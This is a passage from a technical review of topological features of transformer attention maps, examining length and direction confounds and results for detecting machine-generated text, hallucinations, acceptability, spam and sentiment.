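This kind of bound is close for network weights, though it can be loose in principle. On 10,000 random matrices, the lower bound that Girrbach and colleagues compute from row and column maxima was off by an average of .004, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also trained simple linear classifiers on three image datasets and found that the logarithm of the variance of the weights explained about 99% of the variation in neural persistence within each dataset. In the later layers of deeper networks, large weights had no relevant arrangement in rows and columns, and neural persistence was roughly equivalent to the variance of the weights.

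Attention matrices do have such arrangements, including the stars around sinks, so the result for deeper networks may not apply to them. The result is still a good reason to expect that simple attention statistics can often replace H0 features, and to test whether they can.

### Text length

The H0 features contain the length of the text. H0M is H0S divided by n − 1, the number of finite bars, and AlMarri rearranges this to

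n = 1 + H0S / H0M

which holds whenever H0S is above zero. In the example, 1 + 1.5/.5 = 4. Rescaling each feature before training doesn't remove the information, because the rescaling is reversible.

Text length also affects individual features. If a head spreads its attention evenly over n tokens, every bar has length 1 − 1/n, H0S is (n − 1)²/n and the entropy is log(n − 1). Going from ten tokens to twenty raises H0S from 8.1 to 18.05 and H0M from .90 to .95, although the head attends evenly in both cases. The larger feature set of Kushnareva and colleagues depends on length even more directly, since it includes the number of bars.

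This matters when the classes differ in length. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) measured how well response length alone separates factual answers from made-up ones. Length had a ROC AUC of .96 on the HaluEval benchmark and .56 on TruthfulQA, so a detector could score very well on HaluEval while detecting little except length. When the paper compared only answers of similar length, the scores of attention-based measures (other summaries of the same matrices, not H0 features) fell by up to .28. Cutting every text to the same number of tokens avoids the problem if all the texts are long enough.

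The H0 features contain sentence length, but a classifier may not use it. Logistic regression can't compute the ratio in AlMarri's formula, although it can use H0S or the entropy as a rough substitute. Length doesn't always help, either. On AlMarri's sentences, a classifier given only the number of tokens called every sentence acceptable. Neither the formula nor this result shows whether the H0 classifier relied on length. Testing that would require comparing sentences of equal length or removing the effect of length from the features.

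### Direction

Symmetrisation discards information before the filtration begins. AlMarri demonstrates this for the mean with three tokens. First let every token spread its attention evenly, so that all weights are 1/3. Then add a circulation: each token moves some weight, say .2, from the previous token in the ring A, B, C to the next one. Rounded to two places, the matrix becomes:

| Token | draws on A | on B | on C |
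| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | .33 | .53 | .13 |
| B | .13 | .33 | .53 |
| C | .53 | .13 | .33 |

For each pair of tokens, one direction has gained exactly what the other has lost, so their mean is still 1/3 and both H0 bars are still 2/3. However, the average absolute difference between the two directions, taken over all entries of the matrix, rises from 0 to .27. The bars also stay the same for any other added table whose rows sum to zero and whose opposite entries cancel, as long as no attention weight becomes negative.

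Taking the maximum does better on this example. The larger weight in each pair is .53, so the bars shrink from .67 to .47. But the maximum is the same whichever way the attention circulates. If each token moved the weight from the next token to the previous one, the result would be the transpose of the matrix above, with rows and columns swapped, so "A draws on B" would become "B draws on A". The maximum of two numbers doesn't depend on their order, and neither do the mean, the minimum and the product, so any feature computed after symmetrisation is the same for a matrix and its transpose.

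BERT's previous-token and next-token heads come close to this case. In their pure form, their attention maps are transposes of each other except at the first and last tokens, and they have identical barcodes.

Features of a directed graph don't necessarily change when every link is reversed. The numbers of directed links, strongly connected components and directed cycles all stay the same. So does the Directed filtration of Perez and Reinauer, because a triangle whose sides form a directed cycle still forms one after the reversal. These features can distinguish circulating attention from even attention, but not one direction of circulation from the other. Among the features in the usual sets, only the distances to ideal patterns can distinguish the two directions, since they treat the previous and the next token separately.

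Dahlem and colleagues prove a similar limit for spectral measures, which use the eigenvalues or singular values of a matrix (numbers that describe how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions). They divide each column of the attention matrix by the square root of that column's total and call the result M. They prove that any measure that depends only on the singular values of M or on the eigenvalues of its symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2, has the same value for M and its transpose, Mᵀ. This is because a matrix and its transpose have the same singular values and the same symmetric part. Dahlem and colleagues say the limit applies to several published detectors of made-up answers, including one based on the eigenvalues of attention graphs.

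The theorem concerns the direction of attention, not the amount of asymmetry. Dahlem and colleagues measure that amount by comparing the size of (M − Mᵀ)/2 with the size of M. Transposing M flips the sign of (M − Mᵀ)/2 but doesn't change its size, so measures that can't distinguish M from Mᵀ can still detect how asymmetric M is.

They also prove that all transpose-blind measures together lose only direction. For any fixed matrix M, the function ‖X − M‖² · ‖X − Mᵀ‖² is transpose-blind because it has the same value for X and Xᵀ, and it is zero exactly when X is M or Mᵀ. A matrix that agrees with M on every transpose-blind measure must also make this function zero, so it is either M or Mᵀ.

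In a decoder, the mask rules out the transpose of any attention matrix with weight off the diagonal, so the direction of every link is known in advance. Measures that give a matrix and its transpose the same value therefore lose nothing by ignoring direction, though a particular measure, such as one singular value, still discards most of the matrix. AlMarri's circulation can't occur in a decoder, since it requires attention to later tokens. The loss of direction is mainly a problem for encoders such as BERT.

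*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) introduced MTop-Div, a score for flagging answers that a source does not support. Dahlem and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't cover MTop-Div, and they are right that it isn't a spectral measure. But it still doesn't capture the direction of attention, because Bazarova and colleagues compute it on an undirected graph. Little information is lost here, because every link between the answer and the prompt runs from the answer back to the prompt.

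Whether direction would help a classifier depends on the task. AlMarri's H0 features scored below simple attention statistics that include asymmetry, but AlMarri doesn't claim that the lost direction explains the gap. Dahlem and colleagues tested a similar question on 15 combinations of model and dataset. They trained classifiers to recognise made-up answers from three transpose-blind features, then added the spread of the asymmetry measure across heads. After they controlled for length, the added feature clearly improved the ROC AUC in five combinations, by at most .089, and the average change was .012.

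The asymmetry measure in that test is itself insensitive to direction, so the test shows only that the amount of asymmetry adds a little information. The only reported check of direction was exploratory and used a measure that does distinguish M from Mᵀ. That measure added information in some settings but was not reliable as a general detector.

### Different structures, same barcode

A barcode records how strong the links are but not which tokens they join. Kushnareva and colleagues say that their Betti features use neither the order of the tokens nor the token to which each weight belongs. Renumbering the tokens therefore leaves the barcode unchanged, and even graphs of different shapes can have the same barcode.

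To turn the tree of the invented matrix from a chain into a star, change two of its rows. Token C now puts .50 on A and .10 on B, instead of the reverse, and token B puts .10 on each of C and D, instead of .15 and .05. Under the maximum, the distances are:

| Matrix | A–B | B–C | A–D | C–D | A–C | B–D | Shape of tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | .4 | .5 | .6 | .8 | .9 | .9 | chain C–B–A–D |
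| Changed | .4 | .9 | .6 | .8 | .5 | .9 | star around A |

The chain and the star both have H0 bars of .4, .5 and .6, and in the plain graph their loops are born at .8, .9 and .9. Every feature based on the plain barcode or on β0 and β1 is therefore the same for both. Only H1 with filled triangles differs, because the chain has a loop from .8 to .9 and the star has none.

Simple statistics don't separate the two matrices any better. The average row maximum, diagonal weight and asymmetry are identical for both, and the average row entropy differs by less than 0.01.

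A chain and a star can represent different syntactic structures. In "Yesterday Anna visited Paris", the other three words all depend on the verb. In "Read extremely long books", "extremely" depends on "long", "long" on "books" and "books" on "read". If each word in an attention head attended only to the word it depends on, always with the same weight, the two sentences would have the same H0 bars, leaving aside BERT's special tokens. There are n^(n−2) different trees on n labelled tokens, or 100 million for ten tokens, and they would all have the same H0 barcode if all their links had equal weight.

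Exact coincidences are unlikely in real text, because the weights vary too. As AlMarri notes, rewriting a sentence can change the attention matrix, so a change in structure may show up in the bar lengths. A classifier also receives separate features from 144 heads, many of them specialised. It can learn that a strong link in one head means something different from a strong link in another. However, the barcodes don't identify the words, so the classifier can't learn from them whether two heads link the same pair.

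The H0 barcode can miss a linguistic link even in a specialised head, such as the BERT head that links direct objects to their verbs and otherwise attends mostly to the separator. Suppose a noun puts .8 of its attention on its verb in one sentence and .8 on the separator in another, while every other token puts .8 on the separator in both. All the H0 bars are .2 in both sentences, so the barcode doesn't show whether the noun attends to its verb. The distance to the separator pattern does change, and so does the matching number at a threshold of .5, which is 1 when every other token links to the separator and 2 when the noun links to its verb instead.

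## Classifiers that detect machine-generated text

Most of the evidence on whether attention-graph features can detect machine-generated text still comes from 2021 experiments by Kushnareva and colleagues, who used text from GPT-2 and GROVER, two models from 2019. The accuracies they reported show how the features compared with other methods of the time, but don't measure how well the features would detect text from a current model.

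### Accuracy on three datasets

In each dataset, humans wrote half of the texts, and a model trained to produce similar texts generated the other half. The human texts in WebText were collected from the web through Reddit, and GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) generated the rest. For the Amazon reviews, the machine half came from GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), which was further trained on such reviews. GROVER, a model for writing news articles, generated the machine half of RealNews.

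| | WebText | Amazon reviews | RealNews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generator | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | GROVER |
| Sampling | pure | pure | top-p |
| Training texts | 40,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Test texts | 5,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Average length, human / machine | 593 / 515 | 179 / 177 | 721 / 519 |
| Vocabulary, human / machine | 220,000 / 532,000 | 47,000 / 49,000 | 98,000 / 75,000 |

In pure sampling, the generator draws each token from its full probability distribution, so it occasionally picks very unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

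Kushnareva and colleagues cut every text to 128 tokens, ran it through a frozen BERT and trained a logistic regression on features from the attention graphs. They compared it with four other classifiers. One used weighted counts of words and word pairs, and another used frozen BERT's vector for the classification token. A third used SLOR, a single score for how predictable BERT finds the text, corrected for how common its words are. The fourth was BERT itself, fine-tuned on the task. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

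| Classifier | WebText | Amazon reviews | RealNews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word counts | 68.1 | 54.2 | 56.9 |
| Frozen BERT's classification token | 77.4 | 54.4 | 53.8 |
| SLOR | 78.8 | 59.3 | 53.0 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 88.7 | 60.1 | 62.9 |
| Counts at fixed thresholds | 86.9 | 59.6 | 63.0 |
| Barcode summaries | 84.2 | 60.3 | 61.5 |
| Distances to ideal patterns | 85.4 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| All three families | 87.7 | 61.1 | 63.6 |

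The full set of features does about as well as fine-tuned BERT, although the only part of the method trained on the labels is a linear classifier. It is one point behind on WebText and slightly ahead on the other two datasets. With 8,000 test texts, an accuracy of 61% has a standard error of about half a point, so leads this small could well be chance. On WebText, the full set beats the other classifiers by 9 to 20 points.

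None of the classifiers does well on Amazon reviews or RealNews, where the best accuracies are 61.1% and 63.6% and guessing would get 50%. According to *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts*, a detector built on GROVER itself recognises GROVER's output perfectly, so the low scores don't mean that the texts are impossible to tell apart. BERT may be a poor basis for this task when it is given only 128 tokens of each text and trained on 10,000 texts.

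Attention graphs contain a signal, but the results for the separate feature families give little evidence that homology is the best way to extract it. The distances to ideal patterns are the least topological of the features, yet they beat the barcode summaries on all three datasets. The threshold counts did best of the three families on WebText and RealNews, but they mix Betti numbers with counts of links and directed cycles.

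### Larger versions of GPT-2

A detector is of little use if it only recognises text from the model whose output it was trained on. Kushnareva and colleagues therefore tested the classifiers trained on GPT-2 Small on text from GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL, which have 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They regard transfer from a small generator to larger ones as the most challenging kind. The classifier that used threshold counts lost less accuracy than the other methods, including fine-tuned BERT, which had been slightly more accurate on GPT-2 Small. They plot these results without giving the accuracies.

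This is good evidence that the features transfer within the GPT-2 family. But all four generators share a design and training data, and all the test texts came from pure sampling, so the experiment can't show whether the features would transfer to a different family of models or to the same model with a different sampling method.

Kushnareva and colleagues also didn't test their features on a domain absent from training, a change that may matter more than a new generator. In 2023, several of the same researchers reported in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* that a new domain lowered the accuracy of one detector far more than a new generator did. The detector was a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT. After training on GPT-2 text, it classified 99.3% of texts correctly when the generator was OPT (a model from Meta)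 and 93.3% when it was GPT-3.5. After training on Wikipedia-style text, its accuracy was 99.0% on more text in that style but 53.5% on Reddit answers.

### Why human text has a lower H0S

Kushnareva and colleagues found that H0S, the sum of the H0 bar lengths, reaches 82% accuracy on WebText by itself, only two points below the full set of barcode summaries. They don't specify whether the 82% comes from one head or all 144. H0S tends to be lower for human texts than for machine texts, which they show for four heads in layers 7 to 9, counting from 0.

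They conclude that BERT's attention on human text concentrates on the spanning tree, and therefore on the structure of the sentence, whereas on machine text it spreads more evenly over all the links. The claim about the tree follows from the definition of H0S, because for texts of equal length, a lower H0S means a spanning tree with more total weight. But the tree consists of the strongest links, whatever they connect, and in many heads most of those go to the separator, so it doesn't follow that attention concentrates on sentence structure.

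A shift in H0S could therefore come from the separator alone. If the other 127 tokens in a 128-token text each put 60% of their attention on one separator, all 127 bars have length .4 and H0S is 50.8. If the share drops to 55%, H0S rises to 57.2, even if the structure of the sentences stays the same. The four heads are in the range of layers where Clark and colleagues found that separators receive more than half of all attention. H0S also rises when tokens shift attention from their strongest links to themselves, because the graph leaves out each token's link to itself, so a higher H0S doesn't necessarily mean that attention is spread more evenly.

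There is also the question of which difference between the texts BERT is responding to. Sampling is an obvious candidate. The machine half of WebText has more than twice the vocabulary of the human half, although it has the same number of texts and they are shorter on average. This suggests that GPT-2 Small, when sampling from its full distribution, produced many odd or malformed words. The two halves of the Amazon reviews have nearly equal vocabularies, and in RealNews the machine half has the smaller one. WebText is also where every classifier did best, including the one based on word counts. (It had four times as many training texts too, so vocabulary can't take all the credit.)

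The sampling method can change how machine text differs from human text on a related measure. The 2023 work estimates the dimension of the cloud of points formed by a text's token vectors. Fluent machine text has a lower dimension than human text on average, but machine text sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, has a higher one. H0S is a different quantity and may not behave the same way. Still, Kushnareva and colleagues never varied the sampling method for a single generator, so the shift in H0S may be a property of pure sampling from GPT-2 rather than of machine text in general.

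SLOR directly measures predictability, which is closely related to sampling. SLOR alone gets 78.8% on WebText, not far below the 82% for H0S, so the two may capture much the same information. A simple test is whether adding H0S improves a classifier that already uses SLOR. On RealNews, though, SLOR is barely better than guessing while the full feature set gets 63.6%, so the full set must capture something that SLOR misses.

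Text length is less likely to explain the shift. The machine texts in WebText vary more in length than the human ones, with a standard deviation of 322 against 177. If lengths followed a bell curve, about 12% of the machine texts and under 1% of the human ones would be shorter than 128 tokens. But unless padding tokens count as part of the graph, a shorter text has fewer bars and so a lower H0S, which would make machine texts look more human. The full classifier could still use length, through the number of bars. Uchendu and Le compared H0 features of BERT's attention graphs with linguistic measures on watermarked and unwatermarked machine text, and the strongest correlation was between text length and the number of H0 values. A text of n tokens always has n − 1 finite bars, so this correlation doesn't support their suggestion that topological features can capture meaning.

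For acceptability judgements, AlMarri compared H0 features with text length and with simple attention statistics. No one appears to have published the same comparison for machine-text detection.

### Text from newer models

The survey by Uchendu and Le, which covers work up to May 2025, lists only the 2021 experiments and *TopFormer* as detecting machine text from topological features of attention weights. There appears to be no published test of the 2021 features on text from models released since 2023, or on RAID, a large current benchmark that includes paraphrased text.

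*TopFormer* (Uchendu, Le and Lee, 2023) comes closest to such a test, but its test is hard to interpret. It fine-tuned RoBERTa to attribute each text to either humans or one of several models, then added H0 features to RoBERTa's final vector. OpenLLMText contains texts by humans and GPT-2, as well as human texts paraphrased by three newer models (LLaMA, ChatGPT and PaLM). SynSciPass contains scientific writing, and Mixset includes text from GPT-4. The scores are macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each author, weighted equally. An author's F1 combines the share of that author's texts that the classifier identifies with the share of its attributions to that author that are correct.

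| Source of the H0 features, as labelled | OpenLLMText | SynSciPass | Mixset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (RoBERTa alone) | .729 | .872 | .771 |
| Attention weights | .897 | .892 | .644 |
| Vectors of all tokens, last layer | .196 | .079 | .096 |
| One vector for the whole text | .752 | .906 | .829 |

The features that Uchendu and colleagues label as attention weights helped a great deal on OpenLLMText and slightly on SynSciPass, but hurt on Mixset. The labels for attention weights and token vectors are probably swapped. The paper gives the attention weights one row per token and 768 columns, which is the shape of the token vectors. It describes the token vectors as 12 square tables with a row and a column for each token, which is the shape of one layer's 12 attention matrices. The feature counts also fit this explanation. With texts of up to 512 tokens, each table gives 511 bars, and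 the method records three numbers per bar. One table therefore gives 1,533 features, the number reported for "attention", and 12 tables give 18,396, the number reported for the token vectors.

If the labels are swapped, the attention matrices gave the results in the third row, which are a complete failure. The third row's score on OpenLLMText, .196, is the same as that of a classifier that calls every text human, and about 96% of the test texts there are human. Even if the labels are right, the experiment doesn't test attention graphs, because the method treats each row of a matrix as a point in space and measures distances between the points. It never uses an attention weight as the strength of a link.

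A recent detector shows that attention maps still differ between human and machine text, though it uses no topology. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *AEyeDE*, ran texts through a decoder and averaged its attention matrices over all heads and layers. They then trained a convolutional network on blocks of 128 by 128 tokens cut along the diagonal of the averaged map. Most of the texts came from RAID, with Cohere's model, Llama 2, GPT-2 XL and Mistral as generators. The last column below is the share of machine texts the detector caught at a threshold meant to wrongly flag 1% of human texts.

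| Test | ROC AUC | Caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One generator, read by a model from the same family | .988–.999 | 89–99% |
| ChatGPT answers (the HC3 dataset) | .995 | 94% |
| Several generators pooled, no Mistral text in training | .789–.807 | 57–59% |
| Paraphrased text, training on one generator | .776 | 23% |
| Paraphrased text, training on pooled generators | .622 | 5% |
| A dataset not used in training (Beemo) | .744 | 15% |

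When training and test texts come from the same generator, the detector is close to perfect and beats all the alternatives on RAID, including a RoBERTa detector. Its lead shrinks when generators are pooled. On paraphrased text with pooled training, it falls behind the RoBERTa detector, which has a ROC AUC of .729. The comparisons don't include a detector based on length alone.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also compared local patterns in the maps between the classes. In HC3, 20.7% of patches for machine text had horizontal bands, against 9.7% for human text. The patterns more common in human text tended to be isolated spots of strong attention. A horizontal band means that a token spreads its attention over several neighbours, so this loosely resembles the 2021 finding that attention is more concentrated on human text. The most distinctive patterns were not consistently the ones the detector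 relied on. The network also receives the position of each weight in the matrix, which a barcode discards, so its results can't show how well topological features would do on the same texts.

Topological features would now have to compete with very accurate detectors. *WaveDetect* (2026) reports nearly 100% accuracy on unaltered GPT-4 and ChatGPT texts from RAID, although some paraphrased texts remain indistinguishable from human ones. Paraphrasing affects some detectors much more than others. In *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (2026), it barely changed the F1 of a RoBERTa detector or of one based on text features. The F1 of Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two related language models, fell by .196.

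### From attention maps to token embeddings

Since 2023, the better-known topological detectors have used token embeddings, the vectors that a model computes for the tokens, instead of attention maps. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts*, by a group that includes Kushnareva and several of her 2021 co-authors, argues that modern models rarely make local errors of grammar or meaning, and therefore looks for a property of the text as a whole. Uchendu and colleagues avoided attention weights because the number of features depends on the length of the text and building the graphs takes a lot of computation.

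The new property is the persistent-homology dimension (PHD). RoBERTa turns each token into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and the method discards the special tokens at the start and end. It then draws random subsets of the points and measures the total length E of each subset's spanning tree. For n points spread over a shape of dimension d, E grows roughly in proportion to n^((d−1)/d). Plotting log E against log n gives a line with slope κ, and

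d = 1 / (1 − κ)

In English, human text typically has a dimension of 9 and machine text a dimension of 8, which correspond to slopes of .889 and .875. The detector therefore depends on a small difference in slope.

The mathematics is the same as for H0S, since the edges of the spanning tree are again the H0 bars. But the edges of this graph are distances between vectors, and the method never uses an attention matrix, so its successes are not evidence for attention-graph features.

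Those successes are mainly in robustness. With false alarms held at 1%, PHD caught 40.0% of GPT-3.5's texts, and 41.2% after a paraphrasing model had rewritten them. Paraphrasing reduced the detection rate of OpenAI's own detector from 30.0% to 15.6%. PHD's accuracy also stayed between 77% and 86% whichever of three domains it was trained and tested on, while the fine-tuned RoBERTa failed under this kind of change. But PHD still missed most of the GPT-3.5 texts at the 1% false-alarm rate, and its threshold needs adjusting for text sampled at a high temperature.

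The dimension is also hard to estimate for short texts, because a small subset may happen to contain tokens that are unusually close together, which distorts the slope. *Short-PHD* (Wei, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reduces this distortion by placing the same unrelated passage in front of every text before computing the dimension. For human stories averaging 153 tokens, this cut the standard deviation of the estimates from 1.49 to .79. It also narrowed the gap between human and GPT-3.5 stories from 1.33 to 1.03, but the reduction in noise outweighed this. On 50-token texts from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the average ROC AUC rose from .653 to .830.

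Kushnareva has since worked with Kuznetsov and other colleagues on another kind of feature, taken from the vectors that Google's Gemma 2 passes from layer to layer. In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kuznetsov et al., 2025), they use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild each vector from a few active features, to separate out patterns that people can try to interpret. They note that no existing detector performs consistently well across unseen kinds of text or is sure to work on new language models.

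## Classifiers that judge acceptability, spam and sentiment

Most published results on acceptability, spam and sentiment use features from a BERT already fine-tuned on the same labels, whereas the 2021 detectors of machine-generated text used a frozen BERT. Classifiers trained on the fine-tuned model's features score about as well as the model itself, but those features may only reflect the model's own classification of each text.

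### Acceptable and unacceptable sentences

An acceptability judgement is a native speaker's verdict on whether a sentence sounds natural and well formed. Linguists have tested theories of grammar against such judgements for over sixty years. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, used them to test neural networks. Their Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) contains 10,657 English sentences from linguistics textbooks and articles, nearly all with the original author's label. About 70% are acceptable. Some examples:

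| Sentence | Acceptable? | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They can sing. | yes | |
| I wrote Blair a letter, but I tore it up before I sent it. | yes | |
| Maryann should leaving. | no | wrong verb form |
| What did Bill buy potatoes and? | no | a question can't ask for one half of "potatoes and …" |
| Kim persuaded it to rain. | no | nobody can persuade the weather |

Warstadt and colleagues left out of CoLA sentences whose only fault is breaking a rule taught at school, such as "Prepositions are good to end sentences with." The unacceptable sentences in CoLA tend to have a single fault and to be very similar to acceptable ones, so a sentence's topic is little help in judging whether it is acceptable.

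The training set has 8,551 sentences, the development set 1,043 and the test set 1,063. The development labels are public, but the test labels are secret, so researchers submit their predictions to a website to get a test score. In both the development and test sets, about half the sentences come from the same 17 publications as the training set (in-domain), and the rest come from six other publications (out-of-domain). Researchers can adjust a classifier until it does well on the development set, so the difference between development and test scores matters.

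Five doctoral students in linguistics judged 200 of the CoLA sentences, and their MCC against the published labels averaged .697 (.713 for their majority vote), so an MCC of around .7 is a rough ceiling. The difference between two classifiers' scores on about 500 out-of-domain CoLA sentences is also uncertain, by about .07 in either direction according to AlMarri's 95% intervals.

There are similar collections in other languages, and researchers are still adding to them, for example with *QFrCoLA* (2025) for Quebec French. Three matter for attention graphs:

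- ItaCoLA, from Trotta, Guarasci and colleagues (2021), in *Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Acceptability Judgments with the Italian CoLA corpus*, has 9,722 sentences from Italian linguistics. One unacceptable example translates as "This woman have impressed me."
- DaLAJ, from Volodina, Ali Mohammed and Klezl (2021), in *DaLAJ*, uses sentences by learners of Swedish. Volodina and colleagues keep one error per sentence, always in the choice or the formation of a word.
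- RuCoLA, from Mikhailov, Shamardina and colleagues (2022), in *RuCoLA*, has 9,837 Russian sentences from linguistics publications and school exams. Its 3,608 out-of-domain sentences come from translation and paraphrasing models, and one of them means "Luke stops luck from doing this."

### Features from frozen models

Cherniavskii and colleagues ran the English, Italian and Swedish sentences through a BERT for each language and through XLM-R, a model pre-trained on many languages. They trained one logistic regression on H0M from every head and another on all three families of features. For comparison, they trained a linear classifier on the frozen model's vector for the classification token. The MCCs for the frozen BERTs were:

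| Sentences | Classification token | H0M only | All features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English, in-domain development | .037 | .338 | .420 |
| English, out-of-domain development | .082 | .372 | .420 |
| Italian, test | .140 | .055 | .352 |
| Swedish, test | .188 | .169 | .289 |

With XLM-R, a classifier using the full set of features had an MCC of .297 on the English out-of-domain sentences, .208 on the Italian test set and .218 on the Swedish one. A classifier using the classification token scored close to 0 on all three.

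Proskurina and colleagues got similar results for English and Russian. They tested BERT and a large RoBERTa in each language, first with the older features and then with chordality and the matching number added. On out-of-domain development sentences, the frozen models scored:

| Frozen model | Model alone | Older features | With the two new features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English BERT | .124 | .335 | .369 |
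| English RoBERTa | .362 | .464 | .476 |
| Russian BERT | .112 | .253 | .270 |
| Russian RoBERTa | .241 | .343 | .358 |

The large improvements over BERT's classification token are weak evidence that the features work well, because that token is a poor baseline. BERT's pre-training prepared its vector for a different task, predicting whether one passage follows another. Comparing the features with other methods is more informative. According to Trotta and colleagues, the best network in the original CoLA experiments had an MCC of .341 in-domain and .281 out-of-domain. The features from frozen English BERT reach .420 on both in-domain and out-of-domain development sentences, which is clearly better, although the older scores are from the test set.

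In Russian the advantage is less clear. Mikhailov and colleagues computed each sentence's probability under a Russian GPT-3 model, corrected it for length, and classified the sentence as acceptable if the result passed a threshold. This method had an MCC of .19 on the linguists' test sentences and .30 on the machine-generated ones. The features from frozen Russian BERT had MCCs of .331 and .270 on the corresponding development sentences, so they did better on the linguists' sentences but probably no better on the machine-generated ones.

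Still, the frozen results are good evidence that pre-training alone makes attention differ between acceptable and unacceptable sentences. It is less clear how much of the difference is topological. H0M by itself does well in English, but it does worse than even the classification token on the Italian and Swedish test sets, and the full feature set is only partly topological.

### Spam, film reviews and fine-tuning

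In their paper on Betti numbers, Kushnareva and colleagues worked only with fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned a separate BERT on each of three tasks: CoLA, a collection of 5,574 text messages labelled as spam or legitimate, and the 5,505 film reviews in the IMDB dataset that were short enough to fit in 128 tokens. They trained a logistic regression on β0 and β1 at six thresholds, first from all 144 heads and then from only the 12, 3 or 1 heads that had done best on the training set. The MCCs were:

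| Classifier | CoLA, development | CoLA, test | Film reviews, test | Spam, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned BERT | .559 | .492 | .833 | .941 |
| Betti numbers, 144 heads | .549 | .508 | .812 | .950 |
| Betti numbers, 12 heads | .532 | .463 | .805 | .878 |
| Betti numbers, 3 heads | .452 | .456 | .799 | .809 |
| Betti numbers, 1 head | .427 | .385 | .735 | .606 |

With all 144 heads, the Betti numbers perform about as well as BERT. They score .016 higher on the hidden CoLA test set and .010 lower on the development set, both well within the noise, and their lead on spam comes from a single message out of 556. Kushnareva and colleagues suggest, in what they call a "daring statement", that the features may contain more general information about the task than BERT's output does, but these results don't support that.

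The results for one head are more surprising. On film reviews, 12 counts from one head classify 86.9% of the texts correctly, although the counts contain no words and a review's sentiment depends mostly on its words. On spam, the score falls much faster as heads are removed. (Perez and Reinauer, who ranked heads by a different method, kept their accuracy on CoLA with as few as ten.)

The most likely explanation is fine-tuning. "It's a charming and often affecting journey" is a positive example from SST-2, a dataset of sentences and phrases from film reviews. Replacing "charming" and "affecting" with "tedious" and "irritating" would make the review negative without changing its syntax. A head that followed only syntax would produce much the same barcode for both versions. But fine-tuning trains BERT to put information about sentiment into the vectors it uses to make its prediction. Later layers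 compute their queries and keys from vectors that already contain some of this information, so their attention weights can differ between positive and negative reviews, and so can the numbers of components and loops. A classifier trained on those numbers would recover BERT's decision even if the shape of the attention graph had played no part in it.

If this is right, more fine-tuning should make the features more informative. Perez and Reinauer fine-tuned BERT for 4, 10 and 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and trained a convolutional network on persistence images from each version. These accuracies are in per cent, for networks designed separately for each task. Ordinary leaves triangles empty and here symmetrises by the mean, while MultiDim fills triangles and symmetrises by the maximum.

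| Classifier | Epochs | CoLA | IMDB | Spam | SST-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 4 | 80.8 | 92.2 | 99.8 | 92.7 |
| BERT | 10 | 82.2 | 91.7 | 100 | 91.5 |
| BERT | 20 | 83.3 | 91.7 | 100 | 91.5 |
| Ordinary | 4 | 81.2 | 90.3 | 99.7 | 90.2 |
| Ordinary | 10 | 83.0 | 90.2 | – | 91.1 |
| Ordinary | 20 | 83.5 | 90.5 | – | 90.9 |
| MultiDim | 4 | 81.5 | 88.6 | 99.6 | 89.6 |
| MultiDim | 10 | 83.2 | 89.4 | – | 91.5 |
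| MultiDim | 20 | 83.4 | 90.0 | – | 90.6 |

Both topological classifiers improve on CoLA and on both sets of film reviews when fine-tuning is extended from 4 to 20 epochs. BERT itself overfits and gets slightly worse on the film reviews, so the topological classifiers catch up with it. One would expect this if longer fine-tuning made BERT's decision easier to recover from its attention.

On CoLA the topological classifiers beat BERT at every number of epochs tested, but by at most one percentage point, or about ten sentences, and by only 0.2 points at 20 epochs. Perez and Reinauer repeated each measurement five times and found standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points on CoLA and the film reviews. But they had only one BERT for each task and number of epochs, so these figures don't include the variation from fine-tuning. Similar accuracy can't establish their suggestion that persistence images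 contain as much syntactic information as BERT's encoding, especially when the features do about as well on sentiment, where syntax should matter little.

Cherniavskii and colleagues provide further evidence for this explanation. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of features that vary most between sentences, without using the labels. In fine-tuned English BERT, the most important principal component consists mainly of simple counts, such as links and connected components, from heads in the last layer, which fine-tuning changes most. A classifier given only this number for each sentence had an MCC of .609 in-domain and .482 out-of-domain, compared with .580 and .536 for BERT itself. A single number from the end of the network therefore captures most of BERT's judgement, as one would expect if the decision were already present there.

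Neither study of spam and film reviews tested features from a frozen BERT, so nobody knows how much of those scores would remain without fine-tuning. For acceptability, a classifier using the full set of features from English BERT has an out-of-domain MCC of .420 when the model is frozen and .565 when it is fine-tuned. Cherniavskii and colleagues list the need for fine-tuning among the limitations of their method.

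### Gains over the fine-tuned model

One reply is that the features sometimes beat the fine-tuned model, which they shouldn't do if they only repeated its decision. Cherniavskii and colleagues report the largest gains. In the table, "features" means a logistic regression trained on the full set of features from the fine-tuned model, without the model's own output.

| Fine-tuned model | Development: model | Development: features | Other sentences | Other: model | Other: features |
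| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, English | .580 | .725 | out-of-domain development | .536 | .565 |
| XLM-R, English | .517 | .683 | out-of-domain development | .489 | .522 |
| BERT, Italian | .351 | .597 | test | .382 | .424 |
| XLM-R, Italian | .397 | .683 | test | .434 | .398 |
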